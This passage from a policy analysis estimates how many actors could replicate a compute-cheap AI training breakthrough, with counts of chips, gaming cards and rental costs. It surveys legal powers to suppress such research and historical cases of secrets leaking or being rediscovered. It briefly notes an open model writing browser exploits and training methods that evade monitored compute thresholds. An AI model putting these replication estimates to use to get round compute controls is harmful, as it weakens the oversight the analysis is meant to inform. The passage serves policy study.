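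### What a gaming card can do

The figure of 10¹⁴ FLOP per second is close to the 32-bit speed of the general-purpose graphics units in the RTX 5090, Nvidia's top gaming card of 2025. The card also has units for multiplying matrices, which is most of the work in a neural network. In 8-bit arithmetic those units reach about 8.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, which is about eight times the card's 32-bit speed and 42% of an H100's 8-bit speed. The RTX 4060, a cheap card from 2023, also passes 10¹⁴ with its matrix units.

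| Chip | 8-bit speed (FLOP per second) | Memory | Time for 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP | Time for 3 × 10²³ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.98 × 10¹⁵ | 80 GB | 29 days | 10 years |
| RTX 5090 | 8.4 × 10¹⁴ | 32 GB | 10 weeks | 23 years |
| RTX 4060 | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ | 8 GB | 16 months | 160 years |

All the times assume one chip at 50% utilisation. Under the lifetime estimate, training would take too long on a single card of any kind. Under Byrnes's estimate, whether one card is practical depends more on the choice of arithmetic. A run that takes 19 months on the slower assumption takes a 5090 only ten weeks in 8-bit, and a hobbyist might wait that long. A method that needed 32-bit precision would lose this speedup. The 5090's 32 GB of memory would also limit how large a model it could train.

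### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were already running. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that quarterly sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the cumulative total grew at the same rate, it would reach about 50 million by the end of 2026. These counts cover only specialised AI chips, not gaming cards, and do not subtract chips that owners have retired.

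Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) attributes over 70% of the total at the end of 2025 to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Google had about 5 million H100-equivalents. Chinese companies had just over 5% of the total, or about a million, and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI used about 600,000. That leaves some 4 million with smaller cloud companies, universities, governments and ordinary firms, a group that Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does not fully break down. Those 4 million would make 250,000 clusters of 16.

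This remainder hardly affects the race to build the largest models, but it is the part that matters most for a method that needs a few servers. The same is true of smuggled chips. A study cited by Epoch AI estimates that smugglers shipped over 100,000 A100s and H100s to China in 2024. Epoch AI points out that smuggled chips are unlikely to add up to the millions China would need to catch up with the American cloud companies. But even if all 100,000 were the slower A100s, they would make about 2,000 clusters, each as fast as 16 H100s.

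Counts by country lead to the same conclusion. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. This is double the Chinese share in the count by owner, which stops at the end of 2025 and covers only what Chinese companies bought openly. 何 (2026) reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, so the average chip there is about half as fast as the average chip elsewhere. That would seriously hinder a project that needs 100,000 chips, but a project that needs 16 could use 32 of the slower ones.

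The remaining 18% of compute is in other countries. Based on the end-of-2025 total, that is roughly 3.6 million H100-equivalents, more than enough for dozens of governments to attempt a server-scale run. A deal between the United States and China would not cover those governments.

A small group trying to repeat the work also doesn't need to own chips. It can rent them, as OpenAI and Anthropic do for nearly all of theirs. At an assumed price of $2.50 an hour for each H100, a run of 10²² FLOP costs about $7,000 and the lifetime run about $210,000.

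Nobody publishes a count of gaming cards, so these estimates apply shares from the monthly hardware survey by Steam, the largest online shop for PC games, to the 132 million monthly users Steam reported in 2021. Cards in the class of the RTX 4090 and 5090 make up roughly 1% to 2% of the survey, or about 2 million cards. Just under a tenth, or around 10 million, are fast enough to finish Byrnes's run within six months. Tens of millions are at the level of the RTX 4060 or above. These figures are rough, because some owners don't use Steam and the user count is from 2021.

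### Who could repeat the result

The table shows the hardware needed to finish each run in six months, again assuming 50% utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic. One H100 completes about 1.6 × 10²² FLOP in that time.

| Training requirement | Hardware for a six-month run | Rental cost | Approximate holders | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP (Byrnes) | One fast gaming card | $1,800 | 10 million | Desktop |
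| 10²² FLOP | One H100 or two top gaming cards | $7,000 | 2 million, if owners of one top card buy a second | Desktop |
| 3 × 10²³ FLOP (lifetime of learning) | 19 H100-equivalents | $210,000 | 13,000 to 65,000 | Server |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 640 H100-equivalents | $7 million | 400 to 2,000 | Server |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 6,400 H100-equivalents | $70 million | 40 to 200 | Data-centre |

The last three counts start from the 5 million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies and the smaller owners held at the end of 2025. Dividing that number by the hardware needed for one run gives the maximum number of holders, which is 260,000 for the lifetime run. The true number must be much lower, because many owners have far more than the minimum. The table uses a range from a twentieth to a quarter of the maximum. That range is a guess, and a government with access to sales records could replace it with a count.

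A partial count already exists for the largest runs. Epoch AI tracks 99 large AI data centres, and its *Methodology* estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's working AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Even the best public survey of the most visible sites may therefore be missing more than half of the hardware.

### What else a copier needs

Repeating the breakthrough takes skill as well as hardware, so someone with 19 H100s who knows nothing about training models is no threat. The skill needed depends on what has leaked. If working code and instructions have leaked, a competent programmer can start the run the same day. If only a description of the idea has leaked, the copier needs people who have trained models from scratch. If only the fact that such a method exists has leaked, the copier has to redo most of the research.

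Suppose, using invented fractions, that 30,000 organisations own enough hardware, one in ten employs someone able to rebuild the method from a description, and one in 20 of those wants to try. That makes 150 attempts. If a gaming card is enough, 10 million people might own the hardware, but perhaps only one in 1,000 has the skill. If one in 20 of those wants to try, there are 500 attempts. The number of owners has risen more than 300-fold but the number of attempts only about threefold, because a much smaller share of owners has the skill. If someone then posts working code that nearly every owner can run, attempts rise to about 500,000. A government facing a method that runs on a desktop computer should therefore care more about whether the code is public than about how many cards have been sold.

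AI tools are making skill less scarce. Bogaart and colleagues describe an experiment in which GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, wrote working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The model worked without human help, starting from published security fixes that had not yet reached users. The researchers could not repeat the result on Chrome. Turning a fix into an attack resembles turning a paper into a training program, since both require filling in and testing steps that the public description leaves out. The comparison is imperfect because an attack either works or fails within minutes, while a faulty training run may appear to be working for days.

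Data could be a firmer barrier if most of the compute saving comes from a curated text collection. A method that learned as a person does would need much less text. A person hears and reads perhaps a few hundred million words by adulthood, and anyone can download many times that. Such a method might instead need years of video or a simulated world to act in, which would be harder to assemble.

Failed experiments use compute that the formula does not count. Most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A copier with the full recipe can skip nearly all of these experiments, but one with only half of it has to find the rest through tests, which can be smaller than the full run. Suppose each test uses 1% of the compute in the lifetime run, or about two days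 on 16 H100s. A hundred tests then take as long as the run itself, and the total time grows from seven months to 14. If the missing ingredient shows its effect only in large runs, the tests must be larger and the delay can grow to years.

Cost would stop few would-be copiers if the training run is below data-centre scale. A university department, a wealthy individual, or a criminal group that has succeeded with ransomware could afford a $210,000 run. Even ten failed attempts at full size would cost only about $2 million. At 10²⁶ FLOP, ten failures would cost $700 million, which only governments and the largest companies could pay.

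### What a tenfold error does

A government's estimate of the training requirement could easily be ten times too high or too low, whether it comes from test runs or guesses about the brain. For the larger runs in the table, a tenfold error in FLOP changes the number of holders by about ten. Near the boundary between server and desktop scale, the same error changes the number much more.

Suppose officials believe that the method needs 3 × 10²³ FLOP. If it actually needs 3 × 10²⁴, a six-month run takes 190 H100-equivalents and costs $2.1 million, and between 1,300 and 6,500 owners could do it. The method is still server-scale, and restrictions on chips would work somewhat better than expected. If it actually needs 3 × 10²², five RTX 5090s are enough, and renting the compute costs $21,000. The method is then desktop-scale, and the possible copiers include anyone willing to spend about that much.

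A government that overestimates the compute needed to repeat the breakthrough spends its effort on controlling server clusters while people train the model at home. One that underestimates it may abandon controls that would have worked. Since officials can't know which mistake they are making, they should work out how many people have enough compute at their estimate, at a tenth of it and at ten times it, and favour measures that make sense in all three cases.

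Any such estimate also goes out of date. If the installed base of chips grows 2.5-fold a year and better methods cut the FLOP needed threefold a year, the number of runs the world's chips could support rises about 7.5-fold a year. An estimate that was right when made would be too low by a factor of ten after 14 months. If methods improved 60-fold a year, the top of the published range, that would take less than six months. A newly discovered method may also improve faster than an old one because nobody has yet tried the easy refinements.

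## Legal powers to restrict a research result

If only a few people know the method, a government will want to order them not to pass it on. The United States has no law designed for this, so officials would have to stretch powers that Congress created for nuclear weapons, patents, exports and foreign emergencies. Barnett and Scher did not settle how strong these precedents are for protecting AI methods. An order based on them would probably hold against a company that wants to keep its method secret anyway, but probably not against a researcher who wants to publish.

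### Secrecy powers in the United States

Under the Atomic Energy Act, certain information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone creates it, even in a private laboratory. Princeton CITP's *AI "Born Secret"?* explains this rule, known as the "born secret" doctrine. Most other government secrets become secret only when an official classifies them. The Act calls the information it protects Restricted Data, which covers the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of plutonium and enriched uranium, and the use of these materials to generate energy. These categories don't include methods for training AI, though the Act might apply to a finished model that could explain how to build a warhead. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) treats the Act as a precedent for classifying AI research, which would need a new law from Congress.

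The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers any technology, but only if someone applies for a patent. If a defence agency thinks that disclosing an invention would harm national security, the patent office must order the inventor to keep it secret. The U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent* limits an order to one year but lets the agency renew it indefinitely. An order in force during a declared national emergency lasts until six months after the emergency ends. The inventor can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and claim compensation. An inventor who breaks the order can go to prison for up to two years.

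US officials routinely impose secrecy orders on patent applications. The Federation of American Scientists (2017) reported 5,784 orders in force at the end of the 2017 fiscal year. Of the 132 new orders that year, 39 applied to private inventors whose work the government had no stake in. IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners' Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025) reports about 50 orders a year from 600,000 applications. But these orders depend on a patent application, and AI companies usually protect training methods as trade secrets instead. Someone could also post a method online without contacting the patent office.

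Officials can also classify research that the government pays for. Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, limits classification to information that the government owns or controls, or that it produced itself or through others. A discovery made under a Defense Department contract could qualify, but one made with a company's own money does not. The defense contract may also require a review before publication. For university grants, a 1985 presidential directive, NSDD-189, makes classification the proper way to restrict the results of basic research and otherwise leaves them free to publish as far as possible. The funding agency would therefore have to act before the paper came out.

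Emergency economic powers mostly concern dealings with foreigners. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, a president who declares an emergency over a foreign threat can block transactions in which a foreign person has an interest, which could stop a laboratory from selling the method abroad. But Congress later barred presidents from using the Act to restrict the export of information in any format, apart from some material that other laws already control. The Defense Production Act lets a president require companies to put government contracts first and provide information, which would help officials learn about the method, but it doesn't authorize stopping anyone from publishing.

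### Export controls and the Anthropic order

Export law gives the US government the fastest way to order restrictions on a research result. The Commerce Department's export regulations cover technology as well as goods. Under them, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's home country. An AI laboratory with many foreign researchers could not carry on normally if it needed a licence for each of them.

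In June 2026 the department sent Anthropic a private notice, called an "is-informed" letter, that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using the company's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 AI models without a licence. Anthropic received the letter on 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Officials feared that users could get around the models' safeguards against hacking, but the letter gave no details. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it shut both models down for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June after the company added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

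S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that such letters need no review by other departments. It is less clear whether this one was lawful. The department normally uses them to stop sales to particular customers, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this order unprecedented. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the order rested on a power to control emerging technologies and on the risk that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models. The firm adds that the regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some item, and that the letter never identified the item. A customer sued to overturn the order. Four members of Congress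 asked in a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), whether the department had skipped a legally required public notice.

A training method fits the definition of technology better than a model does, because it is information about how to develop something. But the regulations exempt published information and basic research that scientists intend to publish and have accepted no limits on. A letter could therefore stop a company from showing the method to a foreign engineer but not stop a professor from posting it publicly. The department could rewrite the exemption quickly. Its November 2026 rule on remote access to AI chips took effect the day it was published, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A rule against publishing would face a free-speech challenge under the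 First Amendment, as the controls on cryptography did in the 1990s.

### The cryptography controls

Until 1996 the State Department regulated strong encryption as a weapon, and exporting it required a licence. The rule worked reasonably well on commercial products, with American companies shipping weakened versions of their software abroad for years, but it worked badly on text. In 1994 the department allowed the export of Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*, which printed working encryption code, but refused a licence for a disk with the same code on it.

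Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student in California, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code, the version that programmers write and read, along with a paper about it. The State Department told him he needed an export licence. A district court ruled in 1996 that source code is speech and that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint, meaning a ban imposed before publication. Late that year, President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's export control list. In 1999 a panel of appeal judges agreed about source code but did not extend the ruling to object code, the version that only machines read. The appeal court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and no higher court settled the question. Looser rules allowed people to post encryption source code online from 2000 after notifying the government.

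From this and later cases, Mark and Scher conclude that American courts would probably protect the algorithms used to train AI, which engineers write and discuss, but not the weights. After a breakthrough that reduces the compute needed for training, the government would therefore have more legal freedom to restrict the finished model than the method, even though the method is what lets others train models of their own.

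### United States v. The Progressive

The closest precedent for a court order restricting a scientific idea is a 1979 case about a magazine article. *The Progressive*, a political monthly, had assigned Howard Morland, a freelance writer, to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. Its editor wanted to show that government secrecy did not protect the country. On 27 February the magazine sent the article to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy. Officials replied that it contained Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The editors refused on 7 March, the government sued on 8 March, and Judge Robert Warren temporarily banned publication on 9 March.

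On 26 March Warren replaced the temporary ban with a preliminary injunction, an order that lasts until trial. His opinion for the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), shows how unsure he was. He first offered both sides a panel of five mediators. He accepted that some of Morland's facts were already public, but found that other vital concepts in the article were not, and that bringing scattered facts together takes skill. He wrote that "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement", but thought the article could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends. He also reasoned that a mistaken ban, unlike a nuclear war, could be corrected later.

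Warren also had to explain why his case differed from that of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War that the Supreme Court had let newspapers publish in 1971. He wrote that those documents were historical, and that in his case Congress had passed a law against the specific kind of disclosure. He added that he could have issued the injunction even without the law. Government lawyers would rely on that sentence in an AI case, since no comparable law covers AI.

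The injunction applied only to *The Progressive*, its staff and Morland, so other people were free to work out the same ideas. In September, a Madison newspaper, the *Press Connection*, printed a letter that contained much of the information. The government then gave up the case. On 1 October, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) without ruling on its merits, and the magazine ran the article in November.

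No appeals court has decided whether the government may forbid private citizens to publish their own discoveries. The usual test comes from the Pentagon Papers case, in which two justices wrote that the government could block publication only if the disclosure would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. In the 1979 case over a magazine article about hydrogen bombs, nobody doubted that the bombs worked. To block publication of a new training method, the government might have to convince a judge that the method would lead to an ability nobody had yet demonstrated. Mark and Scher think a ban on AI research would survive in court only with hard evidence of the danger.

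The amount of hardware a method needs also affects the legal argument. If it runs on a desktop, a reader could start training the same day, so the harm is more immediate than it was with Morland's article. A judge would have less reason to stop publication of a method that needs a data centre, because few readers could use it.

Mark and Scher see better prospects for a law requiring a license to release models, with clear standards, prompt decisions and a right to go to court. They cite a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful conflict resolution, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent. Punishing someone after publication requires a trial, which can reveal more of the secret.

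| Who has the method | Strongest American order on the first day | Would it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| A company that wants to keep it secret | Export letter barring foreign nationals | Probably for weeks, since the company gains from secrecy |
| A university group with federal money | Classification by the funding agency | Depends on the contract, and weak for an ordinary grant |
| A privately funded researcher about to post it | Temporary court ban | Perhaps for days or weeks, and only against the people it names |
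| A researcher who has already posted it | None that would recover it | No |
| A researcher abroad | None, only a request to the other government | Depends on that government |

Officials may not need to issue an order. When Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in cryptography in 2026, they consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when, according to the joint statement published by Anthropic (2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies will not publish their methods. Such cooperation is partly voluntary and partly a response to pressure. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests that AI companies go along with the government's informal reviews of new models because resisting would be worse for them.

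### China, Britain and the European Union

China's government has much wider powers. Its state secrets law, revised in 2024, covers secrets in science and technology, and officials decide what qualifies. The Export Control Law of 2020 covers technology and data as well as goods. It applies when a Chinese citizen or organisation provides a controlled item to any foreigner, and it lets the government temporarily control an unlisted technology for up to two years. A separate catalogue lists technologies that exporters may not send abroad, or may send only with a licence. In 2020 the government added personalised recommendation algorithms to the catalogue, which gave Beijing a say in any sale of TikTok. China's constitution guarantees freedom of scientific research, but its courts cannot strike down a law for violating that freedom. An order not to publish would almost certainly hold against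 a Chinese laboratory. But several leading Chinese companies routinely publish their methods, so officials would have to act before the paper appeared.

British ministers would have to choose between several narrow powers and one broad one. The Patents Act 1977 resembles the American system but also covers inventions that endanger public safety. The Export Control Act 2002 protects ordinary scientific communication and publication unless a restriction is necessary and no broader than it needs to be. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers block someone from acquiring an idea or technique. In 2022 they used it to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company, but they couldn't use it this way against free publication, because there is no buyer to block. The broad power is the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets ministers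 make emergency regulations prohibiting specified activities when there is a threat of serious damage to human welfare, the environment or security. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones.

The European Union cannot classify a private research result, because its treaties leave national security to the member states. Its 2021 regulation on exports of dual-use items (goods and technology with both civilian and military uses) lets a member state require a licence for an unlisted technology on public-security grounds. The regulation's control list exempts basic scientific research and information in the public domain. Most transfers between member states need no licence, so a French export order would not stop a researcher in Paris from sending the method to a colleague in Warsaw.

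### Restricted research in the MIRI draft treaty

All these laws were made for other purposes. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, published by MIRI in November 2025, is an attempt to write one for AI research. Besides its limits on compute, it restricts four kinds of work:

- methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable, or dramatically reduce the compute needed to develop it
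- training methods that spread the work outside monitored sites or evade the compute thresholds
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The first item describes a compute-cheap breakthrough almost exactly. Under the draft, an international body would sort restricted research into two classes. Controlled research could continue, but governments would monitor it and make it available to the body for review. Banned research would have to stop, and member states could not fund, host, teach or publish it. The body would decide which work belongs in each class and could change the definitions later.

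The restrictions extend beyond machine learning to any approach that seems likely to lead to superintelligence. Examples include brain-inspired AI, connectomics (mapping the wiring of brains), fast genetic algorithms (which improve programs by a kind of selection), and older AI that follows hand-written rules. Scher and colleagues expect these approaches to need far less compute than current methods, and Byrnes expects the breakthrough to come from research of this kind.

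One objection is that nobody could apply the definition reliably. The draft exempts research on specific applications, yet the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer tested it mainly on translation, so a reviewer at the time could reasonably have exempted it. Magic's saving came from tens of changes, few of which would have looked significant alone. Scher and colleagues answer that an agency would decide day to day what the definition covers, as the American nuclear agency does for Restricted Data. But a physicist can usually tell whether a document describes a bomb, whereas the importance of a training method may become clear only after years of larger runs.

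Another objection is that restrictions would harm ordinary science. Hospitals and universities benefit from cheaper training, and people who map brains are often studying disease. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. But they argue that without restrictions, ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and they consider monitoring those computers morally undesirable even if it were possible. This is their strongest argument, because a research ban would be less intrusive than monitoring everyone's computer. It applies mainly before the discovery. Afterwards, only the bans on publishing and teaching would still help contain the method, and only while few people knew it.

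A government could also abuse the power to forbid ideas, for example to protect a favoured company or silence a critic. Scher and colleagues reply that an unrestricted race could concentrate power far more, leaving one to ten people in control of superintelligence. To limit abuse, they propose international control, a narrow scope and openness about how governments use the rules. Even if they are right about the race, the draft's definition may still be too broad.

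A law could set a clearer threshold by using a measured saving in compute, so that researchers would at least know when it applied to them. It might require anyone who matches a published model's performance with a hundredth of its training compute to report the result and wait for a short review before publishing. In the United States even this would be a restraint on speech, and Congress would have to pass the law before the discovery for it to help on the first day.

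## How long the method and the trained model can be kept from spreading

A training method can spread even if its developers are ordered not to publish it. Other researchers can rediscover it independently, and an insider or a spy can pass it on. In the best-documented cases from physics, cryptography and AI, outsiders took between four months and 16 years to catch up. A new AI training method would probably fall near the short end of that range, because thousands of people are already looking for one.

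### Fission and the bomb

Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, chemists in Berlin, published their discovery of nuclear fission in January 1939. Physicists soon saw that if each splitting uranium atom released two or more neutrons, those neutrons could split further atoms in a chain reaction. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, asked colleagues in several countries not to publish their neutron measurements, so that Germany would not learn from them. Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led a group in Paris, refused. He replied that the proposal was reasonable but came too late, because an American news service had already reported similar work. His group published its neutron count in *Nature* on 22 April. Two days later Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth, chemists in Hamburg, wrote to the German war ministry about a possible uranium explosive.

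The physicists tried again in 1940, when Europe was at war, and this time American journals agreed to send fission papers to a review committee. Physicists at Columbia University also withheld a measurement showing that very pure graphite absorbs few neutrons, which makes it a cheap material for slowing neutrons in a reactor. In Heidelberg, Walther Bothe tested less pure graphite and concluded that graphite would not work, and the German programme turned to heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much the error mattered, since the German army also objected to the cost of purifying graphite.

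In early 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving in the air force, visited a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign scientists had reacted to a discovery of his. He found no reaction, and he noticed that the leading American and British researchers had stopped publishing anything about fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin that April. His letter may not have been decisive, because Soviet agents had sent Moscow details of the British bomb research months earlier. Outsiders would learn less from such a silence today, because the leading AI companies already publish little about how they train their models.

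The United States tested its first fission bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union followed in August 1949. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, had given Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb copied it. Historians usually estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union one or two years. Much of the four years between the tests went into finding uranium and building reactors.

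The Soviet Union tested a two-stage hydrogen bomb in November 1955, three years after the United States. The spy Klaus Fuchs could not have passed on the design, because he left Los Alamos in 1946, about five years before Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam worked it out. Soviet physicists probably found it largely by themselves, in 1954. The slowest part of the Soviet bomb project was getting uranium and building reactors. Someone copying a training method would face no equivalent delay if the method ran on servers they already had.

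### Secret mathematics

Cryptography is a closer comparison, because anyone who understands a piece of mathematics can use it. In 1970 James Ellis, who worked at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, showed that two people could in principle exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical way to do it in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another in 1974. GCHQ kept this work secret until 1997.

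Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, two researchers in California, published Ellis's idea and Williamson's method in 1976. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman published an equivalent of Cocks's method the next year. Outside researchers had matched Ellis after six years, Cocks after four and Williamson after two, without knowing that there was anything to find. GCHQ's mathematicians, who knew of Ellis's idea, had looked for a practical version for three years before Cocks, a new recruit, heard about the problem from a colleague and solved it in an evening.

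Some secrets last longer. In 1974 IBM researchers found a powerful general way of attacking ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis, and kept it quiet at the request of the US National Security Agency (NSA). Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published it in 1990. But very few people outside governments studied codes in the 1970s, and far more now study how to train AI.

### How quickly AI companies catch up

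On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI hid the model's raw reasoning from users and described its training only in outline, mentioning large-scale reinforcement learning. On 20 January 2025, 130 days later, DeepSeek released R1, a model of similar ability, with its weights and an account of how to train it. Within days, a group at Berkeley had reproduced the effect on a small scale for about $30.

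OpenAI had kept its idea to itself for longer than those 130 days. Press reports about Q*, an internal project that apparently led to o1, date from November 2023, 14 months before R1. DeepSeek matched o1 about four months after its release showed everyone that the approach worked. The release may also have helped DeepSeek directly, since OpenAI has alleged that DeepSeek trained on answers from OpenAI's models.

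Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the best open models were five to 22 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the test. In late 2025, it estimated that the average gap was about three months. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped AI development on its own, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They expect the next developer to need a couple of years if both countries stopped.

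These figures compare the abilities of models, but a rival can match a model by using more chips or different data, without finding the original method. They also usually start from a model's release, by which time its developer may have had it for months. A company that found a compute-cheap method and released nothing would probably keep its lead for longer than the figures suggest.

### A simple model of rediscovery

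Suppose that n teams work on problems close enough to the method to find it, and that each has a probability r of finding it in a given year. If r is small and the teams work independently, the expected wait until one of them succeeds is

wait = 1 ÷ (n × r)

If each team finds the method at a rate of 2% a year, the first discovery takes five years on average with ten teams and six months with 100. The actual wait can differ a lot from the average. The probability that none of n teams has found the method after t years is e^(−n × r × t), where r is the yearly rate per team. The chance that at least one team finds it within the first year is therefore 18% with ten teams and 86% with 100.

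Leaks shorten the wait further. If k people know the method and each has a yearly probability q of passing it on, the expected wait becomes 1 ÷ (n × r + k × q). Fifty insiders with a 1% yearly chance each reduce the five-year wait to 17 months, but they reduce the six-month wait only to about five months. Keeping insiders quiet is therefore most useful when few outsiders are searching.

The number of teams depends on how much hardware the method needs. The inputs in this table are guesses, with a lower yearly chance for the smaller teams.

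| Scale | Teams that could find it | Yearly chance for each | Expected wait | Chance the secret lasts a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre | 20 | 2% | 2.5 years | 67% |
| Server | 200 | 1% | 6 months | 14% |
| Desktop | 2,000 | 0.2% | 3 months | 2% |

Knowing that a method exists raises both n and r. A laboratory director might think there is a 5% chance that a thousandfold saving is possible, and that a year's search would find it one time in five if it is. The search then has a 1% chance of success, so the director will probably spend the money on something else. After a credible report that someone has done it, the same search has a 20% chance. More laboratories start looking, and they keep going after early failures that would once have stopped them. If the report raises n, the number of teams, from ten to 50 and r, the yearly chance for each, from 2% to 6%, the expected wait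 falls from five years to four months.

The formula is too simple in at least two ways. Teams that have read the same papers tend to try the same ideas, so 100 teams may search no more widely than 20 independent ones, which makes the true wait longer. The rate r also changes over time, because many discoveries become possible only after some other advance, such as a faster chip or a new mathematical tool. Everyone gets that advance at about the same time, which helps explain why people working independently so often make the same discovery at about the same time. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such cases in 1922. A government should therefore not assume that a method nobody found for 30 years will stay hidden for another 30.

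### AI agents and the Navier–Stokes dispute

In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open problem in mathematics that asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down by producing infinite speeds. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, which would take a single agent about 100 years running without a break.

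The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about their unpublished work. OpenAI denies seeing that work and says the prompts Buckmaster typed into its coding tool in the preceding two months could not have influenced its model.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but both accounts suggest that a method is hard to keep within one group. If Buckmaster is right, hearing about an approach was enough for a company with many agents to finish the work in four days. In OpenAI's account, a second group reached the result without any hint.

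Ten thousand copies of one model share the same training and blind spots, so they don't count as 10,000 independent teams. In the formula, they raise r, one company's yearly chance of finding the method, but leave n, the number of teams searching, unchanged. This still matters a great deal. If agents raise r from 2% to 20% for each of ten companies, the expected wait falls from five years to six months. Agents that anyone can rent or download also raise n, because three people can then run a search that once needed a department.

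Agents may speed up the search for a training method less than they speed up mathematics. A computer can check a finished proof, but the only way to check a training method is to train something with it, so the number of available chips limits the search. That limit is weakest for a method that can train a model on a desktop computer. If one test takes an hour on a gaming card, a company with 1,000 cards can run 24,000 tests a day.

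### The weaknesses withheld in December 2026

The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found in 2026 are an ongoing test of how well companies can keep a method secret after admitting it exists. On 2 December the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive US government networks to switch immediately to newer encryption standards, and revealed that AI companies had privately reported the weaknesses. The agency named no broken algorithm, but published a list of algorithms that operators should look for in their systems.

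An expert guessed the answer from that list the same day. Valsorda (2026), who maintains a widely used cryptography library, noticed in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that the list covered every elliptic curve except two larger ones and left out RSA, the other common system. Elliptic curves are the mathematics behind the keys that protect most web connections. Valsorda concluded that curves with 256-bit keys were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. Another cryptographer, Nadim Kobeissi, objected that the NSA had dropped P-256, the best-known of these curves, from its approved list a decade ago, so its absence now proves little. int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) collects both views.

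More details followed within days. Schneier (2026) wrote on 3 December, in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken, a term cryptographers use to mean weaker than expected. On 5 December Anthropic published the joint statement, in which the two companies confirmed that they had "separately found" weaknesses but did not say where.

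*Cryptography rumors are getting more specific* (Cook, 2026) describes speculation that a new algorithm cut the strength of a 256-bit elliptic curve from 128 bits to 85. Each bit of strength doubles the attacker's work, so the attack would be about nine trillion times easier. Cook estimates it would still cost between $10 million and $1 billion.

The method itself had not leaked by 7 December. Nobody outside the small group briefed on it knows what an attacker needs besides the public key, or whether the attack extends to larger curves. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) writes that, as he understands it, those people are sworn to secrecy and risk being cut off from further information if they talk.

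The companies are also withholding the exact dates of their discoveries, which would show how long rediscovery took. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Identified, OpenAI Reproduced Elliptic-Curve Weakness* (2026) puts Anthropic's discovery in October and OpenAI's in November, but names no source. If the dates are right, OpenAI found the weakness about a month after Anthropic did. It is unclear whether OpenAI knew by then that there was something to find.

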